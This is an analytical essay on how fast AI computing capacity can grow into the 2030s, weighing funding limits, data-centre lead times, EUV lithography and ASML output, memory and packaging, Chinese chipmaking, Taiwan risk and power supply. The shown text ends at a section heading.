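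Sevilla and Edelman expect fast growth if automation succeeds. Edelman thinks automating all jobs would bring growth of at least 30% a year for five years or more. Sevilla expects automating all cognitive tasks to bring growth of about 10% a year, with a shortage of robots preventing faster growth. Sevilla also expects AI revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 to raise growth from about 2% a year to 4%.

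None of these growth rates would be enough to keep compute growing at its present pace. With AI's share of output fixed and each dollar buying 1.4 times as much compute each year, purchases of compute would grow as follows:

| Growth of the economy | Growth in compute purchases |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.43-fold |
| 4% | 1.46-fold |
| 10% | 1.54-fold |
| 30% | 1.82-fold |
| 79% | 2.5-fold |

AI's share of output could also rise further if AI were transforming the economy. A rise from 5% to 20% would allow spending to grow 1.8-fold a year for a little over two more years, but that is another one-time gain.

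The timing of faster economic growth is a bigger problem for the tapering objection. Sevilla and Edelman expect 10% growth only after AI can do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people, which is roughly the definition of AGI. They guessed AI would reach that point in 2034 or 2035. Growth that comes from AGI can't fund the compute needed to reach AGI. Only partial automation can help fund it, and Sevilla estimates that its effect on growth around 2030 would be small.

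### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

Many economists doubt that even broad automation would make growth explosive, because the remaining human tasks would hold back the rest of the economy. The economist William Baumol described a similar effect in the 1960s. As some industries become more productive, those that improve slowly take up a growing share of the economy.

Sevilla and Edelman estimate that about 30% of US working time goes to tasks that people can do remotely. Suppose AI does all of those tasks for free, the workers move to the other 70%, and the economy still needs every task in the same proportions. Output then rises to 1 ÷ 0.7 times its previous level, a one-time gain of about 43%. That equals less than four years of growth at 10% a year. Growth would last longer if companies could replace physical work with more remote work, or if AI soon made good robots much cheaper.

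Revenue could run into a similar limit. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which AI automates well-defined computer tasks but stays poor at long, messy projects. In that case, revenue stops growing once companies have automated everything AI can do. Free models that anyone can run catch up, and the leading labs have to cut their prices. This is the most serious risk to investment in the 2030s, because revenue would level off just as companies were paying for equipment they had bought expecting growth.

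Edelman argues that AI adoption has been extremely fast, since companies can add new features to products that people already use, and AI itself can help them adapt. Revenue growth supports this. Slow adoption would hurt investment by delaying revenue, but it would also leave more revenue to come later. You and Bye expect that if combined revenue passed $300 billion a year and progress then froze in August 2027, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. Slow adoption therefore makes a gradual slowdown more likely than a sudden one, as long as lenders are patient.

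### What would a crash do?

Lenders may not be patient. Sevilla and Edelman compare AI with the British railways and the dot-com boom, where investors also didn't know how much money to put into a new technology. The Nasdaq Composite share index fell by more than three quarters between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't regain its peak until 2015. US telecommunications companies roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003. Internet use still kept growing, partly because companies had already laid far more optical fibre than they needed.

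Before their crash, telecommunications companies had built well ahead of demand, whereas AI labs are short of compute and pay extra to get it quickly. This makes an AI crash less likely now, although a shortage can turn into a glut when several years of orders arrive. A crash would also leave behind less of lasting value, mainly buildings and power connections, because AI chips become outdated within several years, while fibre stayed useful for decades.

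If AI spending halved next year, as telecommunications spending did over three years, and then stayed there, the stock of compute would still grow by about 42% next year. The stock is now growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a single year's purchases are large compared with everything installed before, and next year's chips would be 1.4 times as good for the money. Growth would drop suddenly, as in a stall, but stay well above zero. Companies would have to cut spending by about nine tenths for growth to fall below 10%.

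The long-run effect of a drop in spending depends on whether and when spending recovers. Suppose spending halves for three years and returns to its old level by the sixth year. After three years, the stock of compute is about 40% smaller than it would have been with level spending. After ten years, it is only about 5% smaller, because the newest chips make up most of the total. If spending never recovers, the stock ends up about half as large as it would have been, or roughly two years behind.

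These results assume that chips keep improving at the same pace. Chipmakers would have less money for research after a crash, so improvement would probably slow. But chip prices might fall as buyers disappeared, making compute cheaper for the surviving labs to buy or rent.

### Which revenue paths lead to a taper?

The table combines the revenue thresholds with how spending changes the installed stock. It assumes manufacturers can supply the chips and power that companies are willing to buy.

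| AI revenue until 2030 | Likely spending | Growth in installed compute |
|---|---|---|
| Grows more than about 2.1-fold a year | Grows 1.8-fold a year until about 2030, then with the economy | Stays near 2.5-fold, then tapers towards 1.4-fold |
| Grows about 1.5- to 2.1-fold a year | Stays level or grows slowly | Tapers before 2030, to about 1.5- to 1.8-fold |
| Grows less than about 1.5-fold a year | Falls, perhaps by half | Drops quickly to about 1.4-fold |
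| Shrinks, and lenders withdraw | Falls by nine tenths or more | Stalls |

Only the last path leads to a stall, and it requires a much deeper cut than the telecommunications industry made. The first two are more likely given current revenue growth. Funding limits are therefore more likely to cause a taper than a stall, but they would allow growth of only about 1.4- to 1.8-fold a year in the 2030s, well below today's rate.

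A later crash would also leave compute growth lower. If growth in the stock of installed chips had already slowed to 1.6-fold a year by 2032, each year's purchases would be smaller relative to that stock. Halving spending then would cut growth to about 26% a year, compared with 42% if spending halved next year.

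## How do longer construction times slow growth when money is available?

The lead time of a project is the time from deciding on it to getting usable compute from it. A lab can rent a few thousand chips within days, but a new chip factory takes years to build. As labs spend more, they rely more on projects with long lead times, so compute growth can slow even when investors are willing to pay.

Edelman and a colleague, Anson Ho, modelled this effect for Epoch AI in September 2025. In their model, investors expand about tenfold at a time and check the returns from each expansion before paying for the next. Larger expansions take longer to build, so investors wait longer for each set of returns.

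| What a lab has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

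From the table's first row to its last, investment rises about ten-thousandfold and the lead time rises by four to five years. Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly one year to the lead time. That estimate depends heavily on the last row. A line fitted to the four rows above it rises by only about ten months per tenfold increase.

The investment figures are for a single lab, but labs share the same chip factories. The largest technology companies together already spend well over $300 billion a year, so the industry may need new factories long before any one lab has invested that much.

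### From lead times to growth rates

The model starts with OpenAI, which had compute worth about $15 billion in 2025. Its yearly spending on compute had grown roughly 2.2-fold in a year, from about $6 billion to $13 billion. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes ln(10)/ln(2.2), or 2.9 years. Adding one year makes it 3.9 years, so annual growth falls to 10^(1/3.9), or about 1.8-fold, and stays at that rate.

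These are growth rates in dollars. Compute grows faster, because each dollar buys more of it every year.

Growing 67-fold, from $15 billion in September 2025 to $1 trillion, would take OpenAI until early 2031 at 2.2-fold annual growth and until late 2032 at 1.8-fold. Epoch AI's own dates are about 2030 without longer lead times and about 2035 with them. One extra year per tenfold increase explains only about two of those five years.

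Epoch AI gets a later date because the delays "accumulate". Whether they accumulate depends on when companies place their orders. Suppose a company places an order every 2.9 years, each ten times as large as the last, without waiting for earlier projects to finish. Each order takes a year longer to arrive than the one before, so deliveries come 3.9 years apart.

Now suppose the company orders nothing new until the previous expansion is running and has shown its returns. A late delivery then postpones the next order, which takes a year longer to arrive. The first tenfold increase takes 3.9 years, the second 4.9 and the third 5.9. Annual growth falls from 1.8-fold to 1.6-fold to 1.5-fold.

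Epoch AI's best guess is a delay of a year per tenfold increase, but later in the same article it writes that lead times might rise "by 4 months instead of 8 months". The table shows what each figure implies.

| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Growth if orders stay on schedule | $1 trillion reached | Growth if orders wait for returns (first, second, third tenfold) | $1 trillion reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
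| 4 months | 2.0× | 2031 | 2.0×, 1.9×, 1.8× | 2031 |
| 8 months | 1.9× | 2032 | 1.9×, 1.7×, 1.6× | 2032 |
| 1 year | 1.8× | 2032 | 1.8×, 1.6×, 1.5× | 2033 |

None of these combinations gives 2035, which would require the first tenfold increase to take about two extra years and the second about three, as if one step's delay had already built up by 2025. The article describes its adjustment in words, without a formula, so 2035 is best treated as a rough date.

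The two ordering rules differ by less than a year at $1 trillion, but the gap widens later. With a one-year delay per tenfold increase, a company that orders on schedule would have about five times as much compute by 2040 as one that waits. In practice, funding limits would stop both companies before they got that far, because even the smaller stock would be worth more than $10 trillion.

### Do investors wait for returns?

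Recent lending suggests that lenders often don't wait for revenue to rise before they fund construction. According to Epoch AI, lenders arranged much of the nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's building programme in early 2026, before the company's revenue jumped. About $15 billion of it pays for five data centres, and lenders provided that money before construction began.

The rest pays for chips, and lenders release it in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. This resembles the step-by-step investment in the model, but the stages follow equipment deliveries rather than Anthropic's earnings. The companies behind the deal want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of equipment for frontier labs in the same way by the end of 2028, but they haven't raised that money yet. The first deal covers a little over 1 gigawatt, so they are planning a more than tenfold expansion before it has shown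 much return.

Labs have their own reasons to limit how much compute they buy. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that they often have to buy it before they know how much customers will want. They risk shrinking their margins if they buy too much and losing customers if they buy too little.

Longer lead times make this guess much harder. Suppose a lab expects demand to either double or triple each year. The high forecast is 1.5 times the low one after one year, and about five times after four. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026), Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, called the range of possible results a year or two ahead "really, really wide". A cautious lab would order closer to the low forecast, even if lenders offered enough money for the high one.

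Ordering early keeps growth faster, but it can make a later slowdown more abrupt. If labs with two-year lead times stopped ordering, deliveries would continue for two years and then end. The first new capacity would arrive two years after orders resumed.

### Can companies build faster?

xAI finished Colossus 1, the best-known fast build, in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The company saved time by converting an existing warehouse.

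xAI's first site, Colossus 1, had about 139 megawatts of IT power (power for chips and other computing equipment) in September 2024. Its next site, Colossus 2, reached about 946 megawatts in June 2026, roughly 16 months after work began. The second site was nearly seven times as large and took about a year longer, which is close to what Edelman and Ho's rule predicts. Two projects by one company are weak evidence, but they suggest that even an exceptionally fast builder needs more time for larger sites.

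Large sites open in stages. Colossus 2 had 239 megawatts running in October 2025, so its owner could use some of the compute and earn money from it well before the site was finished.

A lab can also build several ordinary-sized sites at once. Anthropic's five new data centres have between 168 and 430 megawatts of IT power each, and several developers are working on them in parallel. Ten times as much compute doesn't require a site ten times as large, so a lab's lead time depends less on its total investment. Building in parallel stops helping when all the sites need the same scarce input, such as chips or gas turbines.

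Companies can also start on permits before they have the money to build. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes how large companies buy land in many places and order transformers and switchgear well before construction. This preparation matters because it can take more than four years to get from buying land to a finished data centre. Construction is only part of that time, taking 1 to 3.6 years from its start to reach 1 gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

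Prepared sites shorten lead times, but if labs use them up faster than developers prepare new ones, the wait goes back to four years or more.

Money also can't easily speed up equipment deliveries. Several major makers of electrical equipment have already sold the next three to four years of output from their main product lines, and expanding production takes two to three years. Buyers pay deposits to hold a place in the queue, but this helps them more than it increases total supply. Suppliers have good reason to expand slowly. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a turbine or transformer factory has to earn back its cost over decades, so at normal margins it is worth building only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years.

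Money couldn't fix the delay at Oracle's New Mexico site for OpenAI. In June 2026 Oracle was promising delivery in the first half of 2027, but the site depended on a new gas pipeline. The state land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators then opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports that Oracle has since issued a force majeure notice, which would protect it financially if the project is late or cancelled.

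### How has the forecast done so far?

OpenAI's spending on compute is growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold, both faster than the 2.2-fold starting rate the model assumed. If the one-year rule is right, longer construction times would cut these rates to about 2.1-fold and 2.4-fold.

This suggests that the starting rate was too low and that a slowdown wasn't as close as Edelman and Ho thought. It doesn't refute the rule, though. Labs can rent chips in data centres that other companies started building years ago, and higher rental prices raise spending without adding compute. Most very large projects that companies approved after September 2025 won't open until 2027 or 2028.

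Construction has run slightly late. In November 2025, Epoch AI named five sites it expected to pass 1 gigawatt of total power, including cooling, in 2026. The outcomes below come from its later estimates of IT power, with 20–40% added for cooling and other overhead.

| Site | Forecast for 1 gigawatt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | By late March |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between April and mid-June |
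| Microsoft Fayetteville | March 2026 (borderline) | Probably still below in November |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Probably still below in November |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | About November |

Epoch AI's dates can easily be wrong by several months, so no single delay means much. Still, all five sites missed their dates.

Expected dates for later sites have moved in both directions. Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be complete by September 2027, but its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts completion in the second quarter of 2028. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030 and used it as an example of a four- to five-year lead time, but Epoch AI now expects it to have about 1.6 gigawatts of IT power in 2028.

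Other analysts disagree about how common delays are. The research firm Sightline Climate expected 30–50% of the large data centres due in 2026 to be late, up from 26% in 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues, who sell a competing forecast, reply that most of the late projects were never realistic, because inexperienced developers announced them without permits, financing or equipment. Their forecast for sites that the largest companies are building for themselves in North America changed by only about 1% over six months. That forecast is more relevant to frontier labs, which get much of their compute from those companies, although some also rely on newer developers.

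Delays also have to keep getting longer to reduce the growth rate. If every project is three months late, compute arrives three months later but grows just as fast. The share of late projects in Sightline's data is rising, which may mean delays are getting longer, but two years of data isn't enough to establish a trend.

The best evidence for the model comes from sites planned for 2028. Epoch AI found that the IT power of the largest data centre has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, but the three record-setting sites due in 2028 have only about half the power that this trend predicts. When Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to the planned sites, it found growth of only 1.5-fold a year. It calls this weak evidence because it has only six past records and five planned ones. Its data also leave out sites where construction hasn't started, and a company that can build as fast as xAI could break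 ground in early 2027 and still open a record-setting site by mid-2028.

So far, investors and labs have behaved more like the company that orders on schedule than the one that waits for returns, so the growth rate is more likely to drop once than to keep declining as Epoch AI forecasts. Industry spending is growing about 1.8-fold a year. If each tenfold increase took one year longer, spending would grow about 1.6-fold a year, and compute would grow about 2.2-fold if each dollar still buys 1.4 times as much every year.

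## How fast can chip, packaging and memory production expand after 2030?

Chip factories take longer to expand than data centres, so chip production is likely to limit compute growth once as much manufacturing capacity as possible has shifted from other products to AI chips. In the early 2030s, chipmakers could probably process about 10–20% more advanced wafers each year. Faster growth would require ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, to keep raising its output.

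### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip starts as part of a silicon wafer, a thin disc 30 centimetres across. A chip factory builds circuits on the wafer in layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it from a stencil called a mask, and then adds or removes material to match the pattern.

A wafer made on the "3-nanometre" process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips has about 70 of these patterned layers, according to the chip analyst Dylan Patel in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview. About 20 of them need EUV light, which has a wavelength short enough to draw the finest lines. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90% of the advanced processors in AI servers, according to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*.

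Memory makers, mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce memory dies on separate wafers and stack them into high-bandwidth memory. One stack can send the processor about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory along the same length of the processor's edge would send at most 0.13 terabytes a second, leaving the processor waiting for data most of the time. But a wafer used for high-bandwidth memory yields only a quarter to a third as many bits as one used for ordinary memory.

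The last step is advanced packaging, in which TSMC or another company mounts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a common base with very fine wiring.

### How much can AI still take from phones and PCs?

Phones and PCs used to take most of the industry's output, so chipmakers could supply the AI boom partly by shifting existing capacity to AI. Patel argues that they have almost none left to shift. Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix.

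*台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, reports that high-performance computing brought in 68% of third-quarter revenue and smartphones 21%. If TSMC gave all its smartphone capacity to high-performance computing, that business would grow by about 30%, but only once. AI accelerators could gain somewhat more by also displacing the ordinary server processors and networking chips in the high-performance computing category. TSMC's smartphone revenue still rose 10% in the same quarter, so phone chips aren't being displaced yet.

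AI has more room to take over existing production in memory, because Patel estimates that consumer devices still account for more than half of demand. Patel also estimates that memory prices have tripled, and expected this to cut phone sales from 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. Most of the lost sales would be cheap phones with little memory, so halving the number of phones would free much less than half of their memory. High-bandwidth memory also uses more wafer area per bit, which reduces the gain further.

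Another measure suggests that AI could still take a much larger share of advanced chip production. *The Binding Constraint* (2026), by the energy data company Enverus, estimates that AI used 20–25% of all EUV passes in 2025 (one pass exposes one layer on one wafer). That is well below Todd's estimate that AI takes half of advanced capacity, perhaps because EUV passes also include memory and chipmakers other than TSMC. Enverus expects AI's share to reach only about 30% by 2030, because other customers have already committed to most of the leading-edge capacity.

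Commitments expire, and AI companies can outbid phone makers. If AI's share of EUV passes rose from 30% in 2030 to 60% in 2035, that alone would add about 15% a year to the growth of AI chip production.

### How many gigawatts of chips can EUV machines make?

Patel's calculation of the limit from EUV machines goes as follows:

1. One gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers on the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 on the older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory.
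2. The 3-nanometre wafers need 20 EUV passes each, or 1.1 million in total. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. An EUV machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. That gives 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours, or about 590,000 passes a year.
4. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines for each gigawatt of chips per year. Patel rounds this to 3.5.
5. Chipmakers already had 250–300 machines. Adding about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a number that rises to 100 in 2030 gives roughly 700 by the end of the decade.
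6. If all 700 worked only on AI, they could produce chips for 700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts of data centres a year.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030. That would take about a quarter of the total.

The 200 gigawatts is an upper limit, and production would stop well short of it because factory floor space would run out long before EUV machines did. To reach it, chipmakers would need 11 million 3-nanometre wafers a year, or about 920,000 a month, plus 34 million memory wafers a year. Patel says no company makes a million wafers a month on any single process.

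Throughput is the least certain number in the calculation. In ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), finance chief Roger Dassen says the current machine processes 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. The real average is surely lower, because manufacturers' ratings usually assume a lighter exposure than many layers need and older machines are slower. But even an average of 150 would double the limit to 400 gigawatts, since each gigawatt would need fewer than two machines.

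### Why do forecasts come out so much lower?

Enverus' base case has AI chip production rising from 1.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 25 gigawatts in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. The base case is an eighth of Patel's 200 gigawatts, which is a limit rather than a forecast. AI's share of EUV machines explains more than half of the gap. If AI gets 30% of EUV passes, Patel's limit falls to 60 gigawatts.

The drop from 60 to 25 is harder to explain, because it would mean that a gigawatt of chips requires more than eight machines instead of three and a half. Packaging is one possible reason, since Enverus calls it the main near-term bottleneck. New machines also take many months to install, so those that ASML ships late in 2030 would add little production that year.

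The base case still looks low. Patel estimated that the United States would add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026 alone, and OpenAI internally forecasts more than 10 gigawatts for its own data centres in 2027. World production of at least 35 gigawatts in 2030 seems more likely than 25.

Chip supply also affects how much computing capacity the forecast revenue could buy. Patel estimates that a gigawatt costs about $50 billion. At that price, the $1.1–1.2 trillion that financial analysts expect large technology companies to spend in 2030 would buy 22–24 gigawatts, close to Enverus' base case. If spending instead grew 1.8-fold a year until it reached $6 trillion, it would buy 120 gigawatts a year, or 60% of what Patel calculates the world's EUV machines could make. At Epoch AI's lower cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the share would be near 80%. Companies on that path would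 run short of chips before the size of the economy limited their spending, and much of the extra money would go into higher chip prices.

### A constant number of machines gives slowing growth

Chip output depends on the total number of EUV machines in use, and ASML's shipments add to that total. If 700 machines are running and ASML ships 100 a year, capacity grows 14% in the first year, 12.5% in the second and 11% in the third. In the tenth year it grows 6%. Over the decade the number of machines rises about 2.4-fold, an average of 9% a year.

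A limit on EUV machine production can't by itself cause a stall. If ASML's output stopped growing, chipmakers would still add capacity every year, but their growth rate would keep falling. Steady exponential growth in capacity requires ASML's output to grow at a steady rate too.

ASML now plans to expand faster than Patel assumed. ASML (2026) expects capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans 30% more for 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring annual capacity to about 110. If the industry began 2026 with 275 machines, the number in use would grow about 25% a year through 2028. The table shows what could happen after that, ignoring retirements.

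| Growth in ASML's yearly output after 2028 | Machines shipped in 2035 | Growth in machines in use, 2031 | Growth in machines in use, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 15% | 9% |
| 10% | 210 | 19% | 15% |
| 20% | 390 | 23% | 21% |
| 30% | 690 | 28% | 29% |

Todd's assumption that chip production will grow 20% a year is therefore plausible for the early 2030s. ASML would have to ship about six times as many machines as it does now for that growth to continue until 2035.

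Faster machines could provide part of the growth in production. ASML plans to introduce a model in 2027 that exposes 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, in small quantities at first. It also sells upgrades for machines already in use, which add capacity without taking up more floor space. Patel says EUV machines have more than doubled in capability since the early models. Doubling over a decade would add about 7% a year.

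Newer chips use up some of that gain. Lithography has risen from 17% of a wafer's cost around 2014 to about 30%, according to Patel, which suggests that each generation needs more of it. Memory, however, could need less EUV per bit. Its makers hope to stack memory cells vertically by the end of the decade or soon after, which would give them far more bits from each EUV pass. Memory accounts for roughly 0.8 million of the 2 million passes per gigawatt, so even if it needed no EUV, the same machines could support only about 1.7 times as many gigawatts.

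### What ASML and TSMC are planning

ASML's expansion plans have grown quickly this year. In March, Patel expected the company to reach a little over 100 machines a year by 2030, even with very aggressive expansion. By July, ASML was considering 110 for 2028. In October, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that two increases of 30% would not be enough to meet demand, and that some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

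The increases planned for 2027 and 2028 are probably the easy ones, because ASML can make them without new cleanrooms (Hsiao, 2026, *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*). Growth after that depends on the new campus and on how fast ASML's suppliers can expand.

ASML has also missed an expansion target before. In 2022 it planned to have capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026. It expects to ship about 65 in 2026, more than 50% above the previous year, so it shipped at most 43 in 2025. Weak orders may explain the shortfall better than production problems, since chipmakers were cutting back in 2023. Either way, a capacity plan made several years ahead is a poor guide to how many machines ASML will ship.

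Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* forecasts that ASML's sales growth will slow from 28% a year from 2026 to 2028 to high single digits in 2029 and 2030. ASML has just agreed higher prices with its main customers, which take full effect from 2028, so single-digit sales growth could mean almost no growth in the number of machines sold, as in the top row of the table. In Morningstar's pessimistic scenario, sales stay flat for two years while chipmakers absorb the machines they have already bought.

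TSMC is expanding faster than it ever has. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), it raised its 2026 capital budget to $60–64 billion, up from about $40 billion in 2025 by Patel's figures. It is building 13 advanced chip and packaging factories in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six more abroad. New 3-nanometre factories should start production in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027, and in Taiwan and Japan in 2028. TSMC also expects to more than double capacity for its newer 2-nanometre process in 2027.

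TSMC's total capacity is growing more slowly than these figures suggest. A new process starts from almost nothing, so doubling its capacity is easy at first, and TSMC makes some of its new 3-nanometre capacity by converting 5-nanometre tools. Total capacity has historically grown by mid-to-high single digits a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. Most of the growth from now on will be in advanced processes, so these can grow faster than the total.

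TSMC's forecast for AI is much higher. In January it expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow 50% to 60% a year from 2024 to 2029 (MarketBeat, 2026). The number of wafers is growing much more slowly, so the difference has to come largely from AI's rising share of them and from more expensive chips.

Firm plans run out before 2030. TSMC has announced $265 billion of investment in Arizona but says the schedule depends on the market, and it hasn't given a capital budget for any year after 2026. ASML won't update its longer-term outlook until June 2027. But TSMC says it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and bring it to high volume, so companies need to decide soon on factories for the early 2030s.

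### Packaging

TSMC spends 10–20% of its capital budget on packaging, testing, masks and some smaller items. That is at most about $13 billion this year, compared with $42–51 billion for advanced chip processes.

Packaging was the main shortage in AI chips a few years ago, and TSMC relieved it fairly quickly because packaging is simpler than chipmaking and its equipment arrives sooner. Patel expects packaging to matter less than chip factories by 2030. Enverus' warning is about the near term, so it doesn't conflict with Patel's forecast.

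AI chips are getting larger, however, so each one uses more packaging capacity. The largest die that a lithography machine can print measures 26 by 33 millimetres. TSMC now mass-produces packages with five times that area and is developing others with nine and fourteen times that area. By area alone, a standard wafer has room for 16 packages of the present size but only five of the largest. Fewer fit in practice, because rectangular packages leave unused space at the edge of a round wafer. TSMC is developing a method that uses rectangular panels instead, partly to hold down the cost.

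Larger packages hold more silicon, so demand for packaging should grow roughly in line with the number of wafers. Companies can add packaging lines at that rate if they order them in time. Packaging is therefore more likely to delay chips by a year or so than to set the growth rate through the 2030s.

### High-bandwidth memory

Memory accounts for about three quarters of the wafers needed for a gigawatt of AI chips. Patel estimates that it also accounts for about 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending in 2026.

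Memory is scarce now because memory makers lost money in 2023 and built no new factories for several years. They started building again only after prices had risen sharply, and a factory takes about two years to build, so Patel expects little new capacity before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron has bought a factory in Taiwan from a maker of older chips, while SK Hynix and Samsung are increasing output at their existing sites.

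New memory factories will probably bring a burst of supply around 2028, just when AI can no longer get more memory by taking it from phones. After that, memory production depends on the same EUV machines as processor production. Memory also has the sharpest boom-and-bust cycles in the chip industry, and a glut in 2029 could lead memory makers to stop building factories again, causing a shortage in the early 2030s.

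### Could trillions of dollars break these limits?

People who expect the production limits to ease point out that the scarce EUV machines are a small part of the total cost. The three and a half machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt costs $50 billion. Doubling the machines' price would add about 2% to the total, and the same machines would make another gigawatt of chips the next year. If AI earns trillions of dollars, chip buyers could pay ASML and its suppliers almost anything to expand.

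So far, though, ASML has raised prices only cautiously, and Hsiao reports that TSMC resisted this year's increase. Higher prices give ASML more money to expand, but it already has plenty (its third-quarter net profit was €5 billion) and struggles instead to find people and parts.

Each EUV machine needs about 18 mirrors with nearly flawless coatings, made by the German company Zeiss. For 110 machines a year, Zeiss has to make about 2,000 mirrors. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and that it would take years to train more. ASML also has to assemble and test each machine in the Netherlands, take it apart, fly it to the customer and reassemble it.

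These obstacles slow expansion more than they cap it. ASML raised its EUV shipments by half this year, and people can learn to make mirrors in five years. The constraint is much looser for 2035 than for 2029 if somebody pays for the training and the buildings well in advance.

Prepayment could persuade suppliers to do that. Nvidia secured its share of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by committing earlier than Google or Amazon, and it has about $90 billion of long-term contracts. Patel imagines an investor paying ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines two years later, but doubts that ASML would agree.

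Like turbine and transformer makers, chip suppliers are wary of building for a boom that may not last. According to Patel, this caution adds up along the supply chain. Nvidia plans for somewhat less than the AI labs ask for, and some companies further down plan for half. TSMC also prefers to give capacity to makers of ordinary server processors, because it considers their growth more stable.

That caution has eased in 2026. TSMC has sent staff to check how American data centres and their power supplies are progressing, and has concluded that demand will exceed supply by even more in 2027. But a fall in AI spending would bring the caution back, and a crash in 2030 could still be limiting chip supply in 2034, after demand had recovered.

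Older factories could increase AI chip production sooner. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested making AI chips on 7-nanometre lines, which need much less EUV or none. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, does about a third as many 16-bit operations a second as the newer B100.

Dylan Patel answers that raw speed understates the difference between older and newer chips, because large models run on many chips at once and lose time whenever data moves between them. On some models, Nvidia's Blackwell chips serve users about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips, although both come from the same generation of factory. A newly designed 7-nanometre chip would recover some of that gain but not all. If compute were valuable enough, companies would build such chips anyway and accept the higher power use. This would increase capacity only once, at a time when electricity was also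 scarce.

Elon Musk's planned TeraFab is more ambitious and aims for a million wafers a month. Patel thinks Musk could put up the building within a year or two but could not quickly develop a chipmaking process to run in it. TSMC is now discussing using the site, on condition that it operates the factory. This would add floor space, but the factory would still need EUV machines.

### Chinese production

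China could become a large additional source of chips in the 2030s, though probably not until late in the decade. According to Patel, all of China's 7- and 14-nanometre production still relies on ASML's DUV machines. Patel is confident that Chinese companies will make their own DUV machines by 2030, perhaps around 100 a year, but calls that number "a shot in the dark". By comparison, ASML plans to be able to make about 130 of its most advanced DUV machines in 2026.

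EUV will take longer. Patel expects China to have working machines by 2030 but not to make many of them. ASML took five to seven years to go from working machines to mass production. At the same pace, China would reach mass production between 2035 and 2037.

Chinese chips would raise the chance that somebody develops AGI, though they would do little for American labs. They would probably add only modestly to world compute in the early 2030s, because chips made without EUV cost more and use more power. By the late 2030s, a country that controls its own supply chain and is willing to build capacity ahead of demand could raise world growth well above what ASML's machines allow.

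### The risk to Taiwan

A war or blockade around Taiwan is the only supply-chain disruption that could make compute growth stall rather than taper. TSMC is building about 70% of its new factories in Taiwan, so they will reduce the world's dependence on the island only slowly.

If a blockade of Taiwan removed 80% of new chips, existing data centres would keep running, but the installed stock of compute would grow more slowly. If it had been growing 60% a year, growth would fall to 12% within about a year, once the chips already on their way had arrived. Replacing the lost factories elsewhere would take most of a decade, because the engineers who know how to run them are also in Taiwan. Forecasts that extend supply trends into the 2030s assume there is no such blockade.

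## How fast can electricity supply for data centres grow in the 2030s?

In the early 2030s, power companies and data-centre developers could probably add about 30–80 gigawatts of electricity supply for AI each year. That would be enough for AI compute to grow about 1.5-fold a year, perhaps 1.7-fold. If compute kept growing at the current 2.5-fold a year, by about 2032 it would need more electricity than they could supply.

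### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

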